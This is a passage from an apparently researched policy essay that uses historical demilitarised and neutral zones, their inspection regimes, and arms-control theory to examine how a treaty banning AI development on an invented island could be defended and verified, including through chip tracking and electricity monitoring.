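Norway joined NATO in 1949. The American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told Norway's ministers that the alliance covered all Norwegian territory, but that the United States would not issue a special declaration about Svalbard. In 1951 Norway placed the islands under NATO's new Atlantic command, after concluding that Article 9 of the Svalbard Treaty allowed it to defend them with arms and to prepare to do so. The Soviet Union protested in two notes that autumn. Norway replied that it had built no base or fortification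 there, would build none, and would let no other state build one.

The Soviet embassy in Stockholm let Norway know that the protest was really aimed at the United States. But American reviews in 1948, 1949 and 1952 had found no need for installations on Svalbard, only a need to keep an enemy from having any. Gustafsson concludes, following Holtsmark, that from then on both sides cared more about keeping the other out than about getting in. This is the clearest historical example of a place that rivals wanted to deny each other but had little use for themselves, and this situation lasted through the Cold War even though Norway belonged to NATO. Norway's restraint in using its rights helped. In 1983 the chief of staff of the Atlantic command, an American admiral, said that the treaty prevented NATO from assigning forces in peacetime specifically to defend the archipelago.

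Russian complaints have revived as relations have worsened. In March 2025 Russia's foreign ministry summoned Norway's ambassador and accused Norway of drawing Svalbard into military planning with NATO. Norway denied breaking the treaty, which it says permits visits by its navy and coastguard. In July 2026 the Russian ambassador in Oslo, Nikolai Korchunov, said that dual-use facilities blurred the limits of the ban on military use, according to RIA Novosti's *Посол России оценил размещение на Шпицбергене объектов двойного назначения* (2026). Bouffard (2026), in *Time to Strengthen the 1920 Svalbard Treaty*, suggests that Norway could address such suspicions by registering and inspecting everyone's technical infrastructure on equal terms.

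Norway has suspicions of its own. Its intelligence service expects Russia to make the Svalbard mining town of Barentsburg less dependent on Norwegian supplies, and China to seek a larger presence on the islands, according to AFP's *Norway says Russia, China seek to up presence on Svalbard* (2026). On 26 November 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed an Arctic strategy that orders further development of the Russian settlements and drops an earlier reference to cooperating with Norway. In Percival's *Putin Orders Development of Russian Settlements on NATO Territory*, a Norwegian state secretary responded calmly, saying that the authorities kept oversight of Russian activities and that the plans matched Moscow's earlier positions. A NATO official confirmed that the alliance's defence guarantee covers the islands.

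Russia still has a reason not to breach the treaty. About two thirds of the submarines it relies on for nuclear retaliation are based on the Kola peninsula, roughly a thousand kilometres from Svalbard, and a breach could bring NATO forces closer to them. Kurir's *UMESTO POLARNOG SVALBARDU PRETI "RUSKI MEDVED"!*, a Serbian account of reporting by Politico, reports the historian Kari Aga Myklebost's view that Russia has taken care to avoid escalation for this reason. She does not rule out Russia testing NATO on Svalbard if it thought the United States would hesitate.

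Norway also defends the zone by controlling who works in it. Svalbard's university centre stopped admitting students from China after the Norwegian security service called them a security risk, according to Luxmoore's *Забудьте о Гренландии*, a Wall Street Journal report in Russian translation. To keep out a rival's AI engineers, a host would need this kind of power more than artillery. But the treaty gives all its parties equal access to the islands for purposes such as mining, so Norway has to exclude people without appearing to discriminate by nationality.

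### Switzerland

Switzerland is usually cited as a territory that stayed out of war because it could defend itself. It has kept an army throughout its recognised neutrality and has not fought a foreign war since 1815. Historians disagree about how much the army contributed to this, especially during the Second World War, when Germany and its allies surrounded the country after the fall of France.

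Switzerland mobilised more than 400,000 soldiers in 1939. In the summer of 1940 its commander, General Henri Guisan, began to move much of the army into a fortified area in the Alps, leaving the lowlands, where most people lived, more thinly defended. German staff officers drew up invasion plans, which at different stages called for between 11 and 21 divisions, but Hitler never ordered the invasion.

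For decades most Swiss believed that their army had deterred a German invasion. Stephen Halbrook's *Target Switzerland* (1998) argues this at length, citing the losses an invader could expect from fighting an armed population in the mountains. Other historians put more weight on Switzerland's usefulness to Germany. Markus Heiniger's *Dreizehn Gründe* (1989) gives thirteen reasons why Switzerland escaped invasion, and the economy is prominent among them. A government-appointed commission of historians under Jean-François Bergier reported in 2002 on the country's dealings with Germany. The Swiss National Bank had bought gold worth about 1.2 billion francs from the German central bank, which gave Germany a currency it could spend abroad. Swiss factories exported arms to Germany, and trains carried German coal through the Alps to Italy.

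Geography helped too. The mountains would have slowed an invasion, and once France had fallen, Germany had no need to cross Switzerland to reach anywhere else. By the following summer most of the German army was in the Soviet Union.

These explanations overlap. Swiss engineers had prepared the main railway tunnels for demolition, so an invader would probably have lost what it most wanted to use. The army only had to make conquest worth less than trade, which it could do without being able to win. This was easier because Germany already gained so much from the trade. Germany's invasions of Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium in the spring of 1940 suggest that an army alone would not have been enough, since all three were neutral and had armies that fought. Germany did not invade Sweden, which sold it iron ore.

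The invented island could build an army like Switzerland's, but it could hardly copy Switzerland's trade. Switzerland was safer because both sides in the war, and Germany above all, could use its banks, factories or railways without occupying it. The island might gain similar protection by renting large amounts of computing power to A and B on equal terms, but the treaty would forbid this.

### The Golan Heights

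Israel took most of the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. After another war in 1973, the two countries signed a disengagement agreement on 31 May 1974. It created a separation zone about 80 kilometres long and at most about ten kilometres wide, between the Israeli-held Golan and the rest of Syria. Syrian civilians ran the zone, but the only soldiers allowed there were those of a United Nations observer force, UNDOF. Each army also had to limit its troops, tanks and guns in further bands on its side of the zone.

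Neither the Israeli nor the Syrian army had the right to enter the zone to defend it, but both were stationed just outside. This arrangement worked well for nearly 40 years, even in 1982, when the two countries' forces fought each other in Lebanon. But it depended on there always being a Syrian state able to keep others out. During the Syrian civil war, rebels captured peacekeepers, and in 2014 UNDOF withdrew from much of the zone and did not return until years later.

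On 8 December 2024 rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. Syrian soldiers left their posts, and Israeli troops moved into the separation zone and onto the summit of Mount Hermon. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the 1974 agreement had collapsed and Israel would not let a hostile force establish itself on its border. Israel told the Security Council that the measures were limited and temporary. The UN said that the agreement remained in force, that Israel was violating it, and that only peacekeepers should be in the zone. Syria's new government said it would respect the agreement.

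Israeli ministers later said the troops would stay indefinitely. The troops were still there in early 2026, when Israel and Syria, with American mediation, agreed on a channel for exchanging intelligence and preventing clashes, but not on a withdrawal.

Israel had a real problem in the first days, because armed men had attacked a UN post in the zone on 7 December and nobody knew who would control southern Syria. That supports the vacuum argument, but Israel's legal claim is much weaker. The Syrian soldiers who fled had been stationed outside the separation zone, where the agreement allowed them to be but did not require them to stay. Syria's government also did not end the agreement, since it said it would keep it. Even an emergency does not justify an indefinite stay. Turkey's second offensive in Cyprus in 1974 raised the same objection. In both cases a neighbour with a stake in the territory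 decided for itself that defence was necessary and how long it would last.

Finland's and Norway's rights have caused less trouble, partly because both are hosts defending their own land and neither could threaten a great power with the forces it kept there. If A and B want someone to have the right to defend the island, the host is a better choice than either of them. A clause allowing outside help should at least set a departure date that only a new agreement could extend.

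### Defensive AI on the island

A ban on AI makes this choice harder, because the host may need AI to defend the island. Its power station, harbour, coastguard and civilian data centre all run on software. Attackers can use AI models to search this software for flaws and write code to exploit them. The defenders have to find and repair those flaws first, and a small team without a comparable model is likely to fall behind. But a model that can find flaws for defenders can also be used to plan attacks, so a rival could plausibly describe the host's cyber defence as military AI work.

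Åland's rule that full defence begins only after an attack would be useless here. Ships take hours to arrive and people can see them coming, whereas an intruder can enter a network in minutes and remain there unnoticed for months. The host would need its defences running from the first day of the treaty. Finland's neighbours would know that something had changed if Finnish troops arrived on Åland, but a defensive model that is always running would give other states no such warning.

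Some of the defence could run outside the zone. The invented treaty allows islanders to use foreign models for civilian purposes, so the harbour company could buy protection from a provider abroad. However, the best providers might well be companies from A or B, which would then see the weaknesses in the harbour's systems. Cutting the island's data cables would also cut off this protection. The ban on military use of foreign models might stop the coastguard from using such a provider, unless the treaty declared the coastguard civilian. Åland offers a precedent, as Finland treats its frontier guard there as a non-military force and no signatory has objected.

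The host alone could be allowed to develop and run defensive AI on the island, as Finland alone may defend Åland. The host has the best claim to this role and is the least able to threaten anyone. But a small government would struggle to hire the engineers and would probably start from a model trained in A or B. The other power would then ask whether the host really controlled the island's defence, as Molotov asked about fortifications that Germany might end up controlling. The host could reduce this suspicion by using a model whose files anyone can download and examine, though experts still cannot reliably predict everything a model will do from its files.

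The treaty could instead cap defensive capacity, for example by reserving 2 of the island's 10 megawatts for cyber defence, enough to run about 1,400 leading chips of 2023. A rival could hardly see such a small facility as a serious threat. But A and B face no limit at home and could attack with a hundred times as much computing power. A fixed cap can also become outdated. Gardberg noted in 1995 that the 6,000-ton limit on Finnish ships around Åland no longer mattered, because warships had become so much smaller. Similarly, 2 megawatts will support more capable AI each year as chips and programs improve, so a limit that was harmless when the parties signed it could later permit a dangerous system.

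A third state or an international body could provide the defence, which would keep A's and B's companies out of the island's networks. Both rivals would have to trust it with access to everything on the island, and most states able to do the work have ties to one of them. It might also leave when the island needed it, or be too weak to help. The League of Nations dissolved and left Finland to defend Åland alone, and UNDOF could report the Israeli advance in 2024 but had neither the strength nor the mandate to stop it. A third party would probably be more useful for checking the host's system than for running it.

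The least bad arrangement is probably for the host to run the defence itself, only on its own networks, using a model that a third party has examined. The cap could limit what the system may do as well as its electricity, for instance by allowing it to scan the island's computers but not anyone else's. This would not fully reassure a suspicious rival, because the host could copy the model to another machine and use it against other networks. But it would give A and B less to fear than a defence that one of them supplied.

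The host could also keep the means to disable the island's chips if anyone seized them, much as Switzerland rigged tunnels with explosives to deny them to an invader. The data centre would then be useless to a power that captured it, and the mechanism could not harm anyone outside the island. But it would not stop an invader that brought its own chips, and a false alarm or a hacker could disable all the island's computers, including the hospital's.

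## What inspection achieved in earlier zones

If the invented island's host ran its own cyber defence, A and B would want somebody to confirm that it was purely defensive. States have checked on zones by sending commissions drawn from both camps, letting each party inspect for itself, hiring a standing observer force, or giving a rival an office in the zone. These arrangements differed most in who could stop an inspection and in what the parties did with the results.

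### Who can block a finding

In July 1962 fourteen states declared Laos neutral at a conference in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union had backed opposing sides in the Laotian civil war, and North Vietnam was sending men and supplies to South Vietnam along trails through eastern Laos. All foreign troops had to leave by 7 October through checkpoints watched by the International Control Commission, whose members were neutral India, Western-aligned Canada and communist Poland.

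In a telegram reproduced in *September-November 1961*, a collection of US diplomatic papers, officials in Washington concluded that only this commission could verify a withdrawal in a way both sides would accept, provided it had "satisfactory terms of reference". The protocol signed in Geneva did not provide them. The commission's members had to be unanimous to find that anyone had broken the main terms, so Poland, as a member, could block a finding against North Vietnam. The commission also needed the Laotian government's agreement to investigate on its own initiative. That government was a coalition of the communist Pathet Lao, neutralists and anti-communists, each with a veto, so the Pathet Lao could prevent such an investigation.

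*Short-Run Outlook for the Laotian Coalition Government* (1962), an American intelligence estimate, reported that inspectors had seen only 15 North Vietnamese leave by 26 September. The analysts thought others had left secretly but that substantial numbers remained. The final count at the checkpoints is usually given as 40. At one checkpoint, the Pathet Lao had shut the inspectors in a fenced compound, supposedly to protect them from wild buffalo. TIME's *Laos* reported an estimate of 10,000 North Vietnamese troops and technicians around the time of the deadline, while the last of 666 American military advisers left on schedule.

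More than 7,000 North Vietnamese troops stayed in Laos, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*. Canada sat on the commission and was an American ally, so its account is not neutral. Nobody could count soldiers who had changed into Pathet Lao uniforms or were living in villages. But even if the true figure was half as high, the checkpoints had recorded only about one in a hundred of the North Vietnamese troops.

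The commission was also far too small. An earlier version had fewer than 100 observers in Laos from 1954 to 1958, though Canada thinks the job required several thousand. In 1962 Canada proposed mobile teams that would make surprise visits, but the Indian and Polish members obstructed the idea. Frederic Benson, in *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accords*, adds that the Polish delegate blocked permanent teams at places where rival garrisons stood close together, and that the Pathet Lao let inspectors into its territory only with prior approval. When the commission did record North Vietnamese violations, the Pathet Lao restricted its movements further, which made later violations harder to record.

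A majority could do a little more in Vietnam, where the same three countries supervised an older agreement. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that commission published a special report in June 1962 over Poland's written dissent, and India wrote a rebuttal to the dissent. Readers could at least see what two of the three members believed and why the third disagreed.

Better inspection would have embarrassed North Vietnam but probably wouldn't have saved the agreement, because Washington already knew roughly what was happening. The September estimate predicted that the North Vietnamese would keep as many soldiers in Laos as they safely could and continue using the trails. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of July 19*, the Pathet Lao let the North Vietnamese turn the border town of Tchepone into a major supply depot. North Vietnam needed that route for its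 war, and the United States did not want to send an army into Laos to close it.

Benson writes that Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, wanted his country's record to be "absolutely clean", so that the communists would take the political blame if the settlement failed. Yet the United States kept supporting the tribal forces it had organised in Laos, at a reduced level and with Thai advisers. Laos's prime minister, Souvanna Phouma, did not press North Vietnam to leave. Each government therefore had some reason to keep the agreement formally in place while the war resumed.

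The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, whose twelve original parties included the United States and the Soviet Union, has no such veto. *On Body and Soil* (Spiliopoulou Åkermark, 2023) explains that the treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though states may use military personnel and equipment for scientific research. Under Article VII, each consultative party (an original signatory, or a state that has joined and does substantial research there) can appoint its own observers. They need no permission to enter any station at any time, examine ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading, or fly over any area. They remain under their own country's jurisdiction, so the state they are inspecting cannot arrest them.

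New Zealand carried out the first inspections under the Antarctic Treaty in 1963, and American observers visited Soviet stations the following year. Dozens of inspections since then have produced no formal finding of a military breach. Recent inspectors have spent much of their time on fuel storage and waste. The record is excellent, but armies would have had little use for Antarctica anyway, and inspectors visit some stations so rarely that they could easily miss a short military project. If they did find one, the treaty would give them no power to stop it. They would report it to the other parties, who would have to decide how to respond.

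The Antarctic rule, which lets each power send its own inspectors, would suit the island better than a commission like the one in Laos. With only two guarantors, a joint commission that required unanimity would let A veto any finding that A had cheated. Under the Antarctic rule, B could check for itself, although other states might not believe its report. A neutral observer in each team could make the findings more credible, if neither power could delay an inspection by objecting to the observer.

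### Observers in Sinai and Ukraine

Egypt and Israel made peace in March 1979, and Israel withdrew from the Sinai peninsula by April 1982. Their treaty divides the border region into strips with different military limits. In the strip nearest the Suez Canal, Egypt may keep a mechanised division of up to 22,000 soldiers with 230 tanks. The middle strip may hold 4,000 lightly armed border troops, and the strip along the Israeli border may hold only civil police and international observers. Israel may keep 4,000 infantry, but no tanks, in a narrow strip on its side of the border.

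The parties had expected the United Nations to supply the observers, but the Soviet Union opposed this, so Egypt and Israel created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) in 1981 with American help. It has about a thousand soldiers from more than a dozen countries and a small group of civilian observers who check that both sides keep to the limits. The observers must carry out checks at least twice a month, and within 48 hours of a request from either government. Either side can therefore have a suspicion about the other's tanks investigated without waiting for a political crisis.

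Egypt and Israel have changed the limits on forces in Sinai by consent. In 2005, as it left Gaza, Israel let Egypt post 750 border guards in a part of Sinai otherwise closed to Egyptian soldiers. After 2011 it accepted many more Egyptian troops, with tanks and aircraft, to fight insurgents there. Without these changes, Egypt would have had to choose between keeping to the treaty and protecting its own security.

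The drawback of flexibility is that the published limits no longer show which forces are allowed. In 2025 Israeli officials accused Egypt of keeping more forces in Sinai than Israel had approved, lengthening runways and digging underground storage sites that might hold missiles. That September Israel asked the United States to press Egypt to scale back the buildup. Egypt replied that its forces were protecting the border and that it had coordinated their deployment with the other parties. It also complained about Israeli troops along the Gaza border. Observers can count tanks and measure runways, but they cannot determine whether a government privately consented to a change or what Egypt intends to do with a longer runway.

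In eastern Ukraine, observers had more technology but much less cooperation. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 required both sides to pull heavy weapons back from the front. The longest-range rockets had to be far enough back to leave a gap of 140 kilometres between the two sides. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which Russia, Ukraine and the Western powers all belong, sent hundreds of unarmed civilian monitors with cameras and drones. In 2017 they recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations. The monitors' task was to establish facts, and their daily reports generally did not say who had fired.

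Armed men often turned back the OSCE's monitors in Ukraine, most often in areas held by Russian-backed forces. A separate OSCE mission watched only two Russian crossing points along the stretch of border that Ukraine did not control, and Russia ended that mission in 2021. The OSCE decides by consensus, so Russia could also end the main mission. After launching its full-scale invasion, Russia refused to extend the mission, which closed in the spring of 2022.

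Andrew Novo, in a CEPA article on a possible peace in Ukraine, blames the failure of Minsk on vague terms and a lack of enforcement. The terms were vague about which political steps had to come first, but the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) in Sinai cannot enforce anything either. Egypt and Israel have both wanted to stay at peace, and the United States, which gives large amounts of aid to each, has had considerable influence over them. In Ukraine, Russia armed one side while denying that it was a party to the conflict, and no outside power would use force to make it comply. Recording more violations could not have made up for these problems.

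More recent proposals for Ukraine include demilitarised zones. An American draft of November 2025 would have had Ukrainian forces leave the part of the Donetsk region they still held, which would become a neutral, demilitarised buffer recognised as Russian territory. President Volodymyr Zelensky responded in December with a plan that also required Russian forces to pull back and had the United States lead ceasefire monitoring with satellites and drones. A Kremlin adviser, Yuri Ushakov, said that Russia's national guard could operate in the zone even if the army did not. At the end of 2025 these were still competing proposals. Monitors could easily see an armed national guard, so better monitoring would not settle whether its presence militarised the zone.

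### Moscow's office on Åland

The Åland islands have had an inspector from a rival power since 1940. That year, Finland signed a treaty that let the Soviet Union run a consulate on the islands to check that Finland kept them demilitarised. A consul who suspected a breach could ask for a joint investigation by Finnish and Soviet representatives. The countries that signed the wider 1921 convention gained no such right.

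Russia inherited the consulate in Mariehamn, Åland's capital, and still had it after Finland joined NATO. Finland closed the Russian consulate in Turku in 2023, in a dispute over diplomatic missions, but left the Mariehamn one open. Many Finns dislike the arrangement, and protesters have gathered regularly outside the building since the invasion of Ukraine. A consul can see a garrison arrive, but can also collect intelligence on Finland and its allies. Closing the consulate would remove that risk, but Finland would lose an easy way of showing Russia that the islands have no garrison, and would give Moscow a legal complaint. If Finland ended the 1940 treaty, as Forsell has proposed, the consulate's monitoring role would end as well.

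The consulate works without surprise visits or a large staff because the ban covers things that are hard to hide on small islands. It would be much less useful against a ban on activities that look the same whether their purpose is civilian or military.

### Antennas that anyone can see

Satellites that photograph the Earth or measure its weather often follow orbits that pass close to the poles. A ground station near the equator can contact such a satellite on only a few orbits a day, but a station on Svalbard can contact it on every orbit, about 14 times a day. The archipelago therefore has one of the world's largest commercial ground stations, with more than a hundred antennas on a plateau above its main town.

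Norway requires operators of satellite ground stations on Svalbard to hold a permit, and it does not allow stations that serve specifically military purposes. Its inspectors can examine the antennas and the operators' records. But a satellite image of sea ice can guide a fishing boat or a submarine, and once the image has left the islands, a customer thousands of kilometres away can pass it on to an air force. Norway could stop a station from signing a contract with a defence ministry, but ensuring that no military ever benefits from the data would be much harder.

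The problem has worried people for years. *Demilitarisation and neutralisation of Svalbard* (Koivurova and Holiencin, 2017) cites *The Satellite War*, a 2011 book in which the Norwegian journalist Bård Wormdal examined the military use of such stations. It also cites an interview from that year in which Willy Østreng, a political scientist who has written on Svalbard since the 1970s, said the satellite station could be problematic. In 2026, Russia's ambassador made a similar complaint about dual-use facilities. Russia has an interest in embarrassing Norway, but the fact that the antennas have civilian customers is not enough to dismiss its complaint.

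Antarctica has the same attraction for satellite operators, and Norway, the United States and China all have satellite equipment there. Koivurova and Holiencin list a 2014 Sydney Morning Herald report about concern over Chinese plans. Some of the equipment supports satellite navigation. A reference station compares its known position with the one it calculates from satellite signals, and the difference helps engineers correct errors in the system. Better corrections help research ships navigate through ice and may also make missiles more accurate.

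Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, an observer can examine a station's antenna, ask what it does and check whether the answer fits its size and direction. The observer cannot normally read encrypted data or trace it to its final user. Finding soldiers at the station would not prove military use either, since the treaty allows military personnel to support science. Inspection works much better for missile launchers, because an inspector can tell what a launcher is for by looking at it.

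### What inspectors might take home

States often refuse inspections even when they have no banned weapons. To explain this, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an arms agreement needs inspections close enough to make cheating likely to be caught. The inspections also must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it learned to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement.

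Their model shows how the first requirement works. Let w be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and t the chance that inspectors catch it if it has not yet succeeded. The cheat pays e for the attempt. It would gain V from success, compared with being caught and punished, and it loses L, the reward for compliance, if the others find out. The model assumes that a successful programme becomes known at once. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the state complies when:

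[w + t × (1 − w)] × L ≥ w × V − e

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheat loses its reward, either because the programme succeeds and becomes known or because inspectors find it first. Suppose L is 3, V is 12 and e is 0.3. If w is 0.1, inspectors need at least a 22 per cent chance of catching the programme in each period. If w is 0.2, they need about 63 per cent. A programme likely to succeed twice as quickly therefore requires far more intrusive inspection. A secretly trained AI model would require an even higher chance of detection, because its success might not become known.

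The second requirement sets an upper limit on inspection. Suppose that inspections able to catch cheating more than half the time would also reveal where the other state's air defences were weakest. A deal would still be possible for the slow programme, with any chance of detection between 22 and 50 per cent, but not for the fast one, because trust would require a higher chance of detection than the inspected state could safely accept.

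Coe and Vaynman calculate that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspectors could learn whether the other side was cheating and nothing else. The inspecting state would see any violation as soon as it began and could respond as well as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This holds within the model, but only if the state stays as ready as it would have been without the agreement. A government that trusts the zone might spend less on its defences and then find that it has no usable response. The Rhineland also makes it hard to assume that a government able to respond will do so.

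Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. The United States had good reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work, and investigators learned of some of it only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. Neither side could reassure the other, and the United States invaded in 2003. Another explanation for at least part of Iraq's behaviour is that Saddam wanted Iran to keep believing he had such weapons.

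Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of German forces, while Britain feared that general inspections would expose its own weaknesses. The powers managed to limit large warships, Coe and Vaynman argue, because spies could check on these without anyone's cooperation. The American carriers and the Japanese and Italian cruisers that exceeded the weight limits suggest that spies were better at counting ships than at estimating their weight. During the Cold War, too, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself, and agreed to inspections when they thought these would reveal little beyond compliance.

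The danger of inspection to the inspected state depends heavily on what else is near the inspected object. Coe and Vaynman write that inspectors could check a ban on producing nuclear bomb material at a few large plants, while checking a ban on turning existing material into bombs might take them into many military bases. They also expect inspection to be riskier for a closed state, or one whose armed forces own the sites, than for an open state with civilian operators.

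A zone between two rivals has an advantage for inspection that their article does not discuss. If A and B both stay off the island, neither has many secrets there for the other's inspectors to find. This is partly why states accepted inspectors in Antarctica more easily than in Laos, where an honest inspection of the eastern trails would have exposed North Vietnam's supply lines to the enemy. The host would bear most of the risk on the island, because it would have to let foreign inspectors near the software that protects its harbour and power station. Its consent would therefore be harder to obtain than A's or B's.

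### Which technologies can be inspected

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the difficulty of this problem depends on two features of the technology. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use. They judge this by the technology's physical features, how it is developed, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly it could be converted. The second, which they call integration, is how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy. When a technology is widespread, an inspector checking one use may learn about many others.

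They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies and 29 episodes in which states tried to limit them or might have done so.

| | Few uses in the armed forces and economy | Used widely in both |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from 1970 | Modest prospects, as with warships; states limit inspectors' access or rely on intelligence |
| Military use hard to recognise | Modest prospects, as with nuclear technology; states accept close inspection | Worst prospects, as with drones and cyber weapons |

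A technology can move from one part of the table to another. In 1964, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, the rockets that launched satellites still looked much like those that carried warheads. By the 1970s, observers could tell them apart because the military missiles stood in underground silos at isolated sites, while the space rockets took off from open launch pads. By contrast, Vaynman and Volpe class satellites as easy to recognise and limited in their uses until 1970, a period when states agreed on the Outer Space Treaty. As satellites spread into more military and commercial work, they entered what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where agreement is least likely.

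The general pattern is persuasive, but the table's most successful category contains only two cases, early space technology and long-range missiles, which is thin evidence. Vaynman and Volpe also don't claim that technology determines the outcome. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman argues in her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

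Their data cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, leaving out communications and components such as microprocessors, so satellite ground stations and AI chips do not appear. They expect that most of the excluded technologies would be widely used and that their military and civilian uses would be hard to distinguish. They note that states have made no agreements to limit these technologies, but do not count this as support for their theory, because states may have had little to gain from restraint. By their criteria, a commercial ground station on Svalbard would have both traits, the combination least favorable to an agreement.

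Geography could still make inspection more acceptable. Vaynman and Volpe found that states could sometimes accept monitoring of aircraft and warships if it stopped at a physical or geographical boundary. An island already has such a boundary, so B's inspectors could visit every large building on it without entering any factory or base in A. They would still need a way to tell civilian computers from military ones when inspecting AI data centres, but they would learn far less about A's wider military strength than they would by searching A's own territory.

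### Time to discover and time to respond

The delay in the formula for compliance includes both the time B takes to detect cheating and the time it then takes to respond. Inspection can shorten only the first. Suppose B would take four years to notice a secret laboratory and three more to act. If the gain from cheating is modest, A complies only when the total delay is six years or less, so it would cheat. If inspectors found the laboratory after one year, the total would fall to four years and A would comply. With the large gain, the limit is two years, so A would cheat even if B discovered the laboratory on its first day, because B would still need three years to act.

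Inspectors cannot shorten those last three years. In eastern Ukraine they reported violations every day, and in Laos the American government knew about thousands of troops whom the inspectors never saw, but this knowledge did not stop the violations in either place.

Inspection helps most when both powers prefer an empty zone and mainly fear each other, because regular visits that find nothing can calm that fear without punishment. This may partly explain Lippert's finding that some lasting agreements between rival powers gave outside bodies hardly any authority. Inspectors should therefore also publish or share their findings when nothing is wrong, since a power that hears only about suspected breaches will tend to overestimate them.

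When one power strongly wants to use the zone, the other has to prepare its response before the inspectors report anything. A and B could agree in writing which purchases, licences or joint projects each would suspend after a confirmed breach, and within how many days. They could also agree on a smaller penalty for refusing entry to inspectors. Otherwise A could lock a hall and turn inspectors away, as the Pathet Lao turned them away in Laos, and B would have to decide how much the refusal proved.

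## Whether a ban on AI development in a zone could be checked

Suppose A lets B's inspectors into the hall on the invented island. They can count the AI chips in its cabinets in an afternoon. But they can't tell by looking whether a chip is training a model to guide missiles or forecasting the weather, and nothing in the hall shows whether A has another hall elsewhere on the island.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two separate tasks for inspectors. They have to check that governments and companies use their declared chips as they claim, and that nobody is using undeclared chips on a large scale. If a ban covers only one territory, inspectors also have to check whether people there are using chips abroad.

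The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with checks of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some of the leading models of 2025. Runs above 10^22 would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (a leading AI chip of 2023) would have to keep the hardware at a declared site that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. The treaty would apply worldwide rather than to a zone, but A and B would need most of the same checks.

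### Finding the chips

Every AI chip on the island would have to arrive by ship or plane, so inspectors could start with sales and customs records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories that can make such chips at fewer than 20. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three of them make all the main processors. Inspectors at those factories could follow each new chip to its buyer. But millions of older chips are already in use, and nobody has kept a central record of them.

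Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips would work better than searching for suspicious buildings. A determined state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips, and several such sites can share one training run. Most data centres also have no AI chips, so inspectors who went from building to building would waste much of their time.

This argument is weaker for a zone. Under a worldwide register, a chip missing from its declared site is itself a warning. The island treaty would let A own any number of chips at home without telling B, so if A shipped some to the island, no list would show them as missing. Customs officers on the island would have to search shipments for them. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years, and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A crate of AI chips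 among ordinary computers is much harder to spot than a missile.

The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone moved AI chips. If the same rule applied on the island, an unannounced shipment would be a breach even if the chips were for a hospital, so B would not have to prove what A meant to do with them.

Satellite photographs can show a new hall, its cooling equipment and its power lines. According to Scher and Thiergart, they probably cannot show whether a data centre contains AI chips, and analysts may even mistake it for another industrial building. Infrared images add information about heat: a data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures because its chips run day and night, while a factory that closes in the evening cools down. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a less robust supplement to the six main kinds of check they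 propose.

A large AI data centre is easier to detect from its electricity use on an island than in a large country. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That would be hard to notice in the United States or China, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have a supply of more than 10 megawatts. On an island with 10,000 such homes, the chips would use more than half as much electricity as all the households combined. Grid meters would not detect a site that generated its own power, so inspectors would also need to monitor fuel deliveries.

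At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the island's 10-megawatt limit allows about 6,700 chips. The clusters that companies now use for their largest training runs can have 100,000 chips or more, but 6,700 are enough to train a capable model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. At the same rate, 6,700 would take less than two days. They could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, in about a week.

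The table below applies that rate to other numbers of chips. The last column gives the draft's rough estimates of how hard a site of each size would be to find.

| H100 chips | Electricity, with cooling | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
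| 100 | 150 kilowatts | 4 months | Perhaps quite difficult |

Real runs would take longer, because chips in large groups spend some of their time waiting for one another. Even so, a site that B might miss could, within a few weeks, finish a run that the MIRI draft forbids. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their conclusions do not extend to a site of this size. The island's small area and few ports would help B's inspectors, but the inspectors would be unwise to rely on satellites and electricity meters alone.

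### Counting the chips and locating them

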